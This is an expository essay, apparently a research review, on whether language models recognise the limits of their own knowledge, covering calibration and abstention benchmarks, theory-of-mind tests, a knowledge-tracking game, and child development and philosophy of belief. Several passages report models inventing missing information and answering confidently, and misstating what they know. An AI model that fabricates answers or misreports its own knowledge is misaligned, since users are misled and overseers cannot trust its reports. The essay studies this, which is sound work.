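When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error. On the science questions, this is about 83% for the smallest model and 94% for the largest, while accuracy rose by 58 points. Calibration improved almost entirely because accuracy rose closer to confidence, which was already high in the smallest model.

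The AUROC column also shows some real improvement. Below 2 billion parameters, the models' confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, while the 14-billion-parameter model did somewhat better than chance. Size didn't guarantee this, since Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89% of the science questions right with an AUROC of only 0.51, though it reached 0.64 on the misconceptions.

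Shen also tested whether such confidence can be used to decide when a model should answer alone. After recalibrating each model on 200 questions, Shen looked for a confidence threshold above which the model's error rate would be reliably below 20%, and found one in only three of 22 combinations of model and question set. In two of these, the model was accurate enough to answer nearly every question, so confidence made little difference. In the third, the largest Qwen model cut its error rate on the misconception questions from about 22% to 14% by answering only 44% of them. Recalibrating with an increasing function can't improve on this, because it leaves the order of the scores, and so the AUROC, unchanged.

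Those models were small, and all the questions were multiple choice. The FinDendro benchmark extends the comparison to much larger models, using direct questions about knowledge. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, built it from 2,226 dated facts about the US economy between 1999 and 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023 or Intel's share price at the end of January 2021. They wanted to test whether models can tell when their own knowledge ends. This matters when testing a model's forecasts on past events, because a model that already knows the outcome isn't forecasting.

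In one version, the model picked the right value from three or four options. In another, each value appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that doesn't know. For the accuracy scores, the researchers left out numerical questions that a model could answer by repeating the previous month's figure, which brought chance accuracy to about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
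|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but scored little better than chance. GPT-5 claimed to know less than it did. The claims in the table cover all 2,226 facts, but the published figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know only about 45% even of the 1,340 facts that counted toward accuracy. Among facts from the period its training covered, it answered 75% of those it said it didn't know correctly. If it guessed whenever it lacked the answer, it had usable information about roughly two-thirds of them.

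Some of this may reflect a strict standard for the word "know". GPT-5 picked the right share price 59% of the time but claimed to know it only 5% of the time. A person who recognizes $55.51 in a list of four prices might also hesitate to say that she knew it. GPT-5's claims were still informative, since it was right 95% of the time when it made them. But part of the difference in accuracy between claimed and denied facts comes from denying knowledge of recent events. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, that difference was 18 points for GPT-5 and 39 for the older, less accurate GPT-4o.

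Models also differed in how accurately they identified where their knowledge ended. GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both fell after the third quarter of 2024. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy dropped to chance after mid-2021, but it continued to claim knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters longer. These claims also depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-5 for a prediction and told it to answer as if it were the end of the previous month, it claimed to know the outcome in 1% of cases instead of 39%, and its accuracy hardly changed. The model was arguably just following the instruction, but its denials then aren't evidence of what it has stored, and its correct answers would look like foresight.

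### Questions that should go unanswered

A model may not know an answer because nobody does or because the model itself never learned it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes the two and notes that the unanswerable questions in an earlier test, SelfAware, have no agreed answer. A model needs to understand a question to recognize that it is of this kind, but it needs information about itself to recognize that it has never learned an obscure fact.

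*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mostly tested the first ability. It combined 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, at least in part. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal taste. Others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. But one group concerns the model's own limits, with questions about events after its training.

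The researchers tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Llama abstained when it should have about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion. Greater accuracy didn't reliably help either. More accurate models abstained more often on math problems with missing information, but less often on questions about events after their training. Another language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, which is enough to detect a large effect of model size but could miss a small one.

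Two models fine-tuned to write reasoning traces did worse, abstaining 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in math and science, where such training improves accuracy most. Letting them reason at greater length raised their accuracy further but generally made them abstain even less. In some traces, the model wrote that information was missing, then made it up and gave a definite answer.

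Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, examined these traces more closely. They gave five reasoning models competition math problems that had been made unsolvable, for example by using an undefined symbol ⊗. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. Otherwise, they either made up the missing details or repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of space.

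The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts partway and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular traces, the model answered "I don't know" at some point. They also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often could. That request reveals that the problem is unanswerable, so the explanations are weak evidence that the model had found the flaw unaided.

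In a separate test, Liu and colleagues avoided this difficulty by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's internal activations. The probe's accuracy rose as the model reasoned, and in most models it passed 80% by the end. The activations therefore contained information about whether the problem could be solved, though a probe can't show that the model was using it. When they used the probe to decide when to remind the model that it could abstain, correct abstentions rose to between 61% and 78%, and accuracy on solvable problems fell only slightly.

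These models did abstain more as they got larger. Among models of the same type, the rate rose from 21% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 14 billion, and in a newer series from 47% at 8 billion to 54% at 14 billion. This doesn't necessarily contradict *AbstentionBench*, whose main results come from models that weren't specifically invited to abstain. Larger models may be better at spotting a faulty question when the prompt tells them to look for faults, but no more likely than small ones to look without being told. Three-year-olds also admit ignorance more readily in some set-ups than in others.

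### Right, wrong and withheld answers

*AbstentionBench* predates the current generation of models. The best recent figures come from a test of the other kind of ignorance, in which every question has an answer that some models lack. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models work without web search, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect answers and abstains $a$ times, its net score is

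$$100\cdot\frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that it didn't get right:

$$\frac{i}{p + i + a}.$$

In the first round, in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but the net score did not. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but it gave a wrong answer, rather than abstaining, on 81% of the questions it didn't get right. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but it abstained more and had the highest net score, 4.8.

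Scores have risen a great deal since then. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The company has also removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is larger than the rise in scores.

These two numbers give Fable 5.2's hallucination rate. It got 79 of every 100 questions right and had a net score of 67, so it answered 12 wrong. That is about 57% of the 21 questions it didn't get right (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). So the most knowledgeable model on the list still gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't have the right one. The table compares it with two models from 2025, using counts calculated from the published rates.

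| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Withheld or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 67 | 57% | 13% |

A perfectly calibrated model could have a hallucination rate close to 57%, so that rate does not necessarily indicate poor self-knowledge. A right answer adds a point and a wrong one subtracts a point, so a model should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Suppose a model is 90% sure on 80 questions, 70% sure on ten and 10% sure on the last ten, and these probabilities are accurate. It answers the first 90 questions, gets 79 right and 11 wrong, and abstains on the rest. Its net score is 68 and its hallucination rate is 52%. Most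 of the questions that a very knowledgeable model gets wrong are ones it had good reason to expect to get right.

A low rate can be just as misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had a rate of only 26% because it withheld so many answers. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. The same may be true of LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters and one of the lowest rates on the current list, at 8%. If such a small model gets fewer than about 7% of these questions right, most of its definite answers are wrong even at that rate. Its low rate does show that a small model can abstain often.

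Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The three best net scores reported by Artificial Analysis are all for settings of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them is 64, so Gemini 4 can't have scored higher than that. Combined with the 4% hallucination rate, this means its accuracy is at most about 66%. It therefore withheld or only partly answered at least a third of the questions, including some that Fable 5.2 got right. It may have abstained because it lacked those answers, or it may have held back answers it could have given, as GPT-5 did when it denied knowing share prices that it could pick from a list. The hallucination rate would be equally low in either case. To find out which happened, researchers would have to make the model answer the withheld questions and count how many it gets right.

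## Do models with a theory of mind apply it to their own ignorance?

A model that misjudges what it knows may lack accurate information about what it has stored, or it may not understand what it takes to know something. In people, that understanding is part of theory of mind, and on Carruthers's one-system theory, a person who can apply it to others can also apply it to herself. Language models have improved quickly at theory-of-mind tests, so researchers can check whether the models have also become better at recognizing their own ignorance.

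### Rising scores

Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, gave 11 models 40 new false-belief tasks. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. The oldest models solved none, two models from late 2022 and early 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) puts GPT-4's score at about the level of six-year-olds. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models without anyone intending it, or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

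*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used a wider set of tests to compare GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B with 1,907 people. The models and the people made almost no errors on false-belief stories. GPT-4 did better than people at recognizing irony, interpreting hints and explaining why characters say things they don't literally mean. It did worse only at recognizing a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes in and calls them horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to answer that the story didn't make this clear.

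When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could infer her ignorance but had avoided stating it as fact. LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original question, but apparently only because it tended to attribute ignorance to characters whatever the story said. Neither model's score on the original question was a good measure of how well it understood what Lisa knew.

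GPT-4 also does well on stories with many nested mental states, such as what one person thinks another believes a third knows. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that it matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth level of nesting.

It is less certain that scaling produced these gains. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models short stories in which someone moves an object. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible locations as the next word. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, while the amount of training text and instruction tuning, a form of post-training, had no reliable effect. But average accuracy was only 56%, compared with 50% for guessing, and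 only 14 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best model, with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

A chapter of van Dijk's *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025) gives post-training a larger role. It compares 11 models with 73 children aged seven to ten. The four base models mostly failed, even though two had about 175 billion parameters. Instruction-tuned GPT models often outscored the children. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning helps because it rewards cooperative communication, which requires taking the listener into account.

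The two studies' results may differ because Van Dijk's models also had to explain their answers, and base models often went off topic. Trott and colleagues needed only the probabilities of two words. Instruction tuning may therefore help models express an understanding of beliefs more than it helps them acquire one. GPT-4 differed from its predecessors in training as well as size, so its scores can't isolate the effect of scale.

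### Small changes to the stories

The first serious challenge to Kosinski's conclusion came within weeks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed one or two details in stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer a probability of 99%.

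Ullman then made the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 still assigned a 95% probability to "chocolate". The probability was 98% when the story stated that Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave 99% to the basket, as if anyone in such a story must have a false belief.

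Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication problems correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorized products instead of learning to multiply, even though it scored 99%.

People make some of these errors too. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. Some of the models' failures may also have little to do with beliefs. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story step by step and concluded that models often miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. A model that missed this would get Sam's belief wrong even if it tracked beliefs perfectly.

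### Contamination and mimicry

Later models might pass the altered stories only because the stories have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a company adds test items to its training data and the next model passes them although it still works in the same way. Strachan and colleagues tried to guard against this by writing new items with the same logic as the published ones. GPT-4 did about as well on these, so it wasn't just reciting answers.

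Even when a test uses new names and objects, a model might produce the right answers by imitating patterns in what people write. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, point out that the text models learn from, and the feedback that shapes them afterwards, come from people who have a theory of mind. They call for tasks with a radically different structure from those in the literature. They also suggest that a model trained specifically on false-belief tests would find false beliefs where there are none, as GPT-3.5 did with the transparent bag.

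Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. Those who say models have one usually show that models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it usually argue that models reach those answers differently. Both sides can be right, but how a model reaches its answers matters more for self-knowledge. If a model attributes ignorance to John by recognizing a familiar kind of story, it may have nothing to apply to itself when the story is unfamiliar.

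### Models from 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 and its contemporaries solve most of the old theory-of-mind tests. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge bias one's estimate of what someone else will think. GPT-5 gave about 100% to the container where the character falsely believed the object to be and 0% to the one where it really was. GPT-4o gave the correct answer only 43% when it didn't know where the object had gone, but about 77% when it did, which is the reverse of the human bias.

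*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new stories based on Ullman's alterations, so that the models could not have seen them in training. With a reasoning trace, Claude scored zero on stories with transparent containers and on stories in which the object sits on a container instead of in it, but got full marks on all the others. The other models did almost as badly on these two kinds, although GPT-5 earned half marks for the transparent containers. Averaged over all the stories, Claude scored 71% with a reasoning trace and 50% without one.

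De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding a solution they could already find sometimes, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. They suggest that the remaining failures occur where a person would picture the scene. This suggestion fits Pi and colleagues' explanation, but it is a guess because there were only two questions for each alteration.

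*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested models through actions instead of questions. Models had to give other characters particular beliefs by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. For example, to make Sally believe an object is somewhere it isn't, a model has to get her out of the room before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than people, though people's results varied less across settings.

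Some models were much worse at acting on another person's beliefs than at answering questions about them. On false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success when it had to act were about an eighth of its odds when it only had to answer questions. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. A good score on questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can use what it has worked out about someone's mind.

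### A game about who knows what

In all of these tests, the model reasons about someone else. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested whether models can act on information about their own states, not just describe them. In March 2026, Ackerman published a game in which models have to act on what they know and what others know.

The model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Each turn begins with a short story in which players enter or leave a room and put objects into containers. Players in the room know everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who enters or leaves. The experimenter then announces which player will have to name the contents of one container, and the model can ask another player what is in a container, tell another player what is in it, or pass. Asking or telling loses half a point, passing loses nothing,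 and a correct answer earns the answering player's team one point.

One scenario tests self-knowledge. All four players are in the room when C puts an apple in the box, and then A leaves. The experimenter will ask A what is in the box. B, C and D stay and could move the apple, and under the rules A would not hear about it. A therefore can't know whether the apple is still there, so the correct action is to ask B. GPT-5 without a reasoning trace chose to pass instead of asking, as if A still knew.

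In a scenario about the teammate, B puts an apple in the bag and leaves the room. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag, while A watches. The experimenter will ask B what is in the bag. B will wrongly answer "apple", so A should give up half a point to tell B about the ball.

The game has 26 scenarios of this sort, each with a different combination of what the players know, and they make up four conditions:

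- **Own knowledge:** The model should pass if it is still in the room and ask its teammate if it has left.
- **Teammate's knowledge:** The model should pass if its teammate is in the room and speak up if the teammate has left and now has a false belief.
- **True or false belief:** The teammate has left in every case, and the model should speak up only if the teammate's belief is false.
- **Teammate or opponent:** The model should help its own side but not the other.

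The researcher tested 28 models and ten people, and the people did well in every condition. Most models from before mid-2025 did poorly unless they could write a reasoning trace, though GPT-4o, from 2024, already scored 90% when tested on the teammate's knowledge. The table shows average scores for seven of the more capable models without a reasoning trace. In the second column, a list of what each player knows replaces the story. In the last column, the story stays, but the model gives a one-word answer instead of choosing an action. That column covers six of the seven models.

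| Condition | Action, from the story | Action, from a list of what players know | One-word answer, from the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own knowledge | 53% | 92% | 62% |
| Teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| True or false belief | 64% | 97% | 99.7% (naming what the teammate falsely believes) |
| Teammate or opponent | 61% | 77% | Not asked |

Five of the seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored exactly 50% on their own knowledge. A model that always chose to pass would get that score if the two kinds of scenario count equally. GPT-5.2 scored 98% on its teammate's knowledge and 98% on telling true beliefs from false ones, but most of the others were much weaker at the latter. In one scenario, B saw an orange go into the bag and then left. Nobody touched the orange, but Claude Opus 4.6 still paid to tell B about it. Without a reasoning trace, only the best model was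 consistently good at judging both what its teammate knew and whether the teammate's belief was true.

Newer models were better at modeling other players, but scores on questions about their own knowledge did not rise with release date or general ability. When the models gave one-word answers, these scores may have fallen with ability. Asked "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?", the seven weakest models still available averaged 74%, and the more capable ones averaged 62%.

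Scores on self-knowledge also had no correlation with scores in any other condition, while the other conditions correlated with one another. This is only weak evidence that the abilities are unrelated, because nearly all the stronger models had the same score on their own knowledge. Even if two abilities are related, their scores won't show it when almost every model fails one of the tests.

### What a reasoning trace adds

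With a reasoning trace, models did well at modeling other players, and some also reached the human level at tracking their own knowledge. In its trace for the apple scenario, GPT-5 reasoned that the players still in the room could have moved things without A seeing it, and then asked B.

The second column of the table suggests why this helps. When A has left the room, the list gives what the box contained at that time and adds, "Things can happen while you are out of the room." Given that list, six of the seven models chose correctly every time when the choice depended on their own knowledge. They could already act correctly on their ignorance but failed to infer it from the story. A model that writes a trace often produces much the same list and can then use it to choose an action.

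The list helped weaker models much less. It raised the seven weakest models' average on their own knowledge from 39% to 49%, although they had no trouble reporting where the objects really were. Deciding what to do about a player's ignorance was a separate difficulty for them.

A reasoning trace doesn't guarantee success. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, faced two nearly identical scenarios in which it saw an object go into a container and then left. In one trace, it noted that it could not see later changes, and it asked its teammate. In the other, it concluded that there had been no changes because the story mentioned none, and it passed instead of asking. Models were more often right when their traces referred to the player as "I" than as "you", but traces with very many "I"s tended to contain emphatic claims that the model knew the answer. Using "I" may be a by-product of reasoning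 well, so telling a model to write "I" might not help.

The researcher also varied how often the players' knowledge changed during the story. Models without a reasoning trace that could do the tasks about the teammate did worse when it changed more often. Adding events that didn't change what anyone knew didn't lower scores in this way. Averaged over 22 models, the score on the teammate's knowledge was 70% with the extra events and 68% without them. The difficulty therefore seems to come from updating what each player knows rather than from the length of the story, as we would expect if the models really do keep track of that knowledge.

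Models with a trace showed the same effect when reasoning about other players but not about themselves. They may have solved the self-knowledge task with a simple rule, such as "if I have left the room, I can't be sure". Such a rule would give the right action in this game however many times players come and go, without the model keeping a running record of its own knowledge.

### Is the failure about the self?

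Contamination is a smaller worry here than with Sally and Maxi. The researcher searched four public collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens in total, for twelve distinctive phrases from the game. Six never appear, five appear fewer than 50 times each, and one, "In the action phase", appears hundreds of times. Developers' private data could still contain similar games.

The payoffs are a more serious problem. Suppose A has left the room and thinks the apple is still in the box with probability $q$. Passing and then answering "apple" earns $q$ points on average. Asking B, who will tell the truth, earns

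$$1 - 0.5 = 0.5$$

points for certain. Asking is therefore better only if $q$ is below one half. The rules don't state how often players move things, so a model that expects most objects to stay where they are should pass, even if it recognizes that it can't be sure. One of DeepSeek-R1's traces contains almost exactly this calculation and ends in a pass.

But the payoffs can't explain the whole result. The payoffs were the same when the models received the list, and most models then asked every time. The one-word questions had no payoffs, yet GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only 52.5% of those about their own knowledge. The game would be a better test if the penalty for asking were smaller. With a penalty of a tenth of a point, asking would be worthwhile whenever $q$ was below 0.9.

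The conditions also differ in whether the story describes a change. When B has a false belief, the story describes the change B missed, but when A has left the room, it describes none, and the model has to consider what might have happened out of sight. That could be harder regardless of who left. In a fair comparison, the story would describe B leaving but no later events, and the question would be whether B knows for certain what is in the box. If models wrongly answered "yes", they would have trouble with unseen possibilities in general, rather than with their own ignorance in particular.

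A model that has read about an apple and acts as if it must still be there resembles the children who claimed to know which of two toys was in a box. The researcher makes the same comparison, citing Rohwer and colleagues, but it is loose because the children never knew which toy was there, while the model's information was once correct and may now be out of date. Many of Meyer and colleagues' three-year-olds admitted their ignorance to a partner, but the game already includes a teammate, and models that had no trace still did poorly.

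The "self" in the game is also a character. The prompt contains everything the model needs to work out what A knows, just as it does for B. The model needs no information about what is stored in its parameters, so it could play perfectly and still invent birthdays. It could also fail the game even if its probabilities accurately separated the birthdays it had learned from those it hadn't. The game tests whether a model can apply the idea of ignorance to the character it plays. The P(IK) experiments of Kadavath and colleagues come closer to testing whether a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

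The human comparison is also weak, because ten selected people can show that the game is playable but not how well people in general would do. The comparison between models doesn't depend on the human results. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 98% of the questions about its teammate's knowledge and every question about its teammate's false beliefs, but little more than half of the questions about its own knowledge. Unseen events may explain part of that gap, but newer models have still become better at judging what others know. They haven't become better at recognizing when the character they play doesn't know something, unless they reason in writing first.

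## Do children and models separate what someone believes from what is true?

In Ackerman's game, models that had left the room acted as if their last information about it must still be correct and the apple must still be in the box. A person in that position might say, "I think it's in the box, but I may be wrong." To mean this, she has to distinguish her belief from the fact. She can say "I don't know" without making that distinction, because she may have no belief about the matter.

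Battistelli and Farneti (2015), in *When the theory of mind would be very useful*, call the failure to separate what someone believes from what is true naïve realism. Their example comes from Alessandro Manzoni's novel *The Betrothed*, set partly during the plague of 1630 in Milan. A passer-by accuses an innocent man of smearing walls with poison. Years later, when others have come to doubt that such poisoners existed, the passer-by replies that one had to have seen it. The passer-by doesn't realize that what they "saw" was partly an interpretation.

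### Perner's account

Josef Perner, who helped develop the partial-ignorance task, published an influential account in his 1991 book *Understanding the Representational Mind* of how children learn to make the distinction. He proposes that young infants have a single model of the world, which they update as things change. In their second year, children begin to use several models at once. A toddler can pretend that a banana is a telephone without getting confused about what bananas are, and she can think about where a toy was yesterday. But she treats each model as a situation, real or unreal, and doesn't yet understand that one thing can represent another incorrectly.

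At around four, children begin to understand that Maxi's belief is about the real kitchen and that he is wrong about where the chocolate is. A younger child can imagine a kitchen with chocolate in the cupboard, but she doesn't understand that Maxi thinks the real kitchen is like that, so she has no reason to expect him to look in the cupboard.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) expresses a similar limit in memo, a programming language for describing how people reason about each other. Suppose a candy box really contains a pencil, and a friend sees only the label. In the full language, a programmer can write that the friend *thinks* the box contains candy, which creates a record of the contents separate from the observer's. A reduced version, memo-junior, has only *knows*, which gives the friend access to the observer's record. The closest program in memo-junior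 therefore wrongly predicts that the friend will guess "pencil", which is the typical error of a three-year-old.

Ignorance seems easier to express in such a language because it requires only the observer's record, which the friend either can or can't access. This could explain why three-year-olds can tell a partner that they don't know which animal is in a box a year or so before they can say that they used to be wrong.

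### Appearances and past beliefs

In the 1980s John Flavell, who coined the word "metacognition", and his colleagues showed children a sponge that looked like a rock. After the children had squeezed it and found out what it was, the experimenters asked them what it looked like and what it really was. Four- and five-year-olds usually answered both questions correctly, but three-year-olds often gave the same answer to both, typically that it looked like a sponge and really was one.

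Three-year-olds sometimes describe how something looks when asked what it is really like. When they saw white milk through a red filter, they tended to say that it looked red and really was red. They seem to settle on one description and use it for both the appearance and the reality. Part of the difficulty may be verbal, since "it looks like a sponge" can also mean "it's probably a sponge".

In 1988, Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington tested whether children make the same distinction about their own earlier beliefs, using a version of the crayon-box test with pencils in a candy box. Three-year-olds often said they had expected pencils. Many of the same children could remember how things had been earlier, for example that a toy house had contained an apple before the experimenters replaced it with a doll. So they could understand a question about the past and had trouble mainly when it was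 about a belief.

Children learn to report their own past false beliefs at about the same age as they learn to predict what others will wrongly think, as in the study by Symeonidou and colleagues. In the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, children answered false-belief questions correctly less than 20% of the time at two and a half and about half the time at three years and eight months. Their accuracy was about the same whether the belief was their own or someone else's. If children could look back at their own past beliefs directly, they should have found questions about those beliefs easier.

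Passing these tests may still not require understanding false belief. In *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind*, Pesch, Semenov and Carlson (2020) describe a simpler rule that would also work: people who haven't seen something don't know it, and people who don't know get it wrong. The standard task has only two places to look, so a child who expects Maxi to get it wrong will point to the cupboard without considering what he believes.

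Adding a third hiding place distinguishes the two explanations, because a child who follows the simple rule can't tell which of the two wrong places Maxi will choose. In one earlier study, 36% of five-year-olds failed the usual version and 65% failed with three places. The rule also predicts that children will make errors when the belief is true. If someone moves a toy while Sarah is away and then moves it back, Sarah will look in the right place, but many four-year-olds say she won't.

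Pesch and colleagues gave both kinds of test to 85 children aged four and five, who did worse on them than on the standard task. However, children with better working memory did better on one of the versions with an extra option, so some of the difficulty may come from keeping track of more possibilities. Other researchers have found that children do better on true-belief questions when these come before the false-belief ones. An easy question can look like a trick after a hard one. Children may therefore fully understand belief at four or closer to six, depending on how much of the difficulty comes from the tests.

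### Does having a belief require the concept of belief?

Perner's three-year-old has beliefs but doesn't yet understand what beliefs are. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought this was impossible. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) sets out his argument from *Rational Animals* (1982). Its premises are that hopes, fears and all other such attitudes depend on a background of beliefs, that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, and that nobody can have that concept without language. It follows that animals and infants have no beliefs, hopes or fears.

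Davidson supports the second premise with the example of surprise. Suppose a man believes he has a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds none. Davidson argues that to be surprised, the man must notice that what he believed differs from what turned out to be true, which requires the ideas of belief and of objective truth.

Davidson's premise that having beliefs requires the concept of belief is hard to accept if having the concept means passing a false-belief test. A three-year-old who fails the test but says she thinks her cup is in the sink would have no beliefs about the cup. Davidson probably meant something weaker, the understanding that things may not be as one takes them to be. But then it looks doubtful that the concept requires language. When Karen Wynn hid two toys behind a screen one after the other and then revealed only one, five-month-olds looked longer than when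 both were there. If this is surprise in Davidson's sense, infants have the concept long before they can speak.

Davidson could reply that looking longer isn't surprise in his sense, because a brain can register that something doesn't match its expectation without representing the expectation as a belief. But if creatures can have expectations and correct them in this simple way, it is less clear why belief should require more.

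Davidson also thought that people get the idea of objective truth by comparing how they and others react to the same things. In the experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, three-year-olds tended to check the boxes again after a partner disagreed with them. This fits that part of his view, even if language isn't essential.

Tyler Burge, who wrote his dissertation under Davidson, gives a more general reply. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Burge argues that perception can represent the world without any concept of objectivity. A shirt looks white in both sunlight and shade, although the light reaching the eye is very different. The visual system corrects for the lighting following certain principles, but neither the system nor the perceiver has to represent those principles, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws.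 Perception can also go wrong, so how things look to an animal can differ from how they are, whether or not the animal thinks about the difference.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes this as part of a long campaign against "hyper-intellectualization", the habit of requiring a thinker to understand what makes her thoughts possible. But Burge's argument is about perception, so someone could accept it and still deny that animals have beliefs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complains that Burge himself assumes, without argument, that beliefs are tied to language-like representations and abstract reasoning.

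Even so, Burge's argument makes Davidson's second premise much less plausible. If a creature can perceive the world rightly or wrongly without the concept of perception, it seems that it could also believe rightly or wrongly without the concept of belief. It needs the concept of belief when it has to report that its belief may be mistaken.

### Finding out what one believes by looking at the world

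People can report what they currently believe without examining their own minds. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that when someone is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers the same things as she would if asked whether there will be one. She thinks about armies and treaties rather than about herself. Philosophers call this the transparency of belief, because she looks through the question about her mind to the question about the world.

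Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, turned this observation into a theory of self-knowledge. He proposes that people follow the rule "If $p$, believe that you believe that $p$." The rule looks unreliable, since many things are true that nobody believes. But a person can apply it only when she takes $p$ to be true, which means that she already believes $p$. Writing $B$ for "she believes that", the rule takes her from

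$$Bp \quad\text{to}\quad B(Bp),$$

and her new belief, that she believes $p$, is correct even if $p$ is false.

No similar guarantee exists for knowledge. If she concludes from $Bp$ that she *knows* $p$, she will be mistaken whenever $p$ is false, because nobody can know a falsehood. And if she has no view about $p$, the rule does not apply. She would have to notice a fact about herself, namely that her thinking about the world had produced no answer.

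Suppose a crayon box contains candies. The table shows what happens when someone answers questions about the box by considering only its contents.

| Question | What she takes to be in the box | Her answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before opening it: "Do you think there are crayons inside?" | Crayons | Yes | Yes |
| Before opening it: "Do you know what's inside?" | Crayons | Yes | No |
| After opening it: "Did you think there were crayons inside?" | Candies | No | No |
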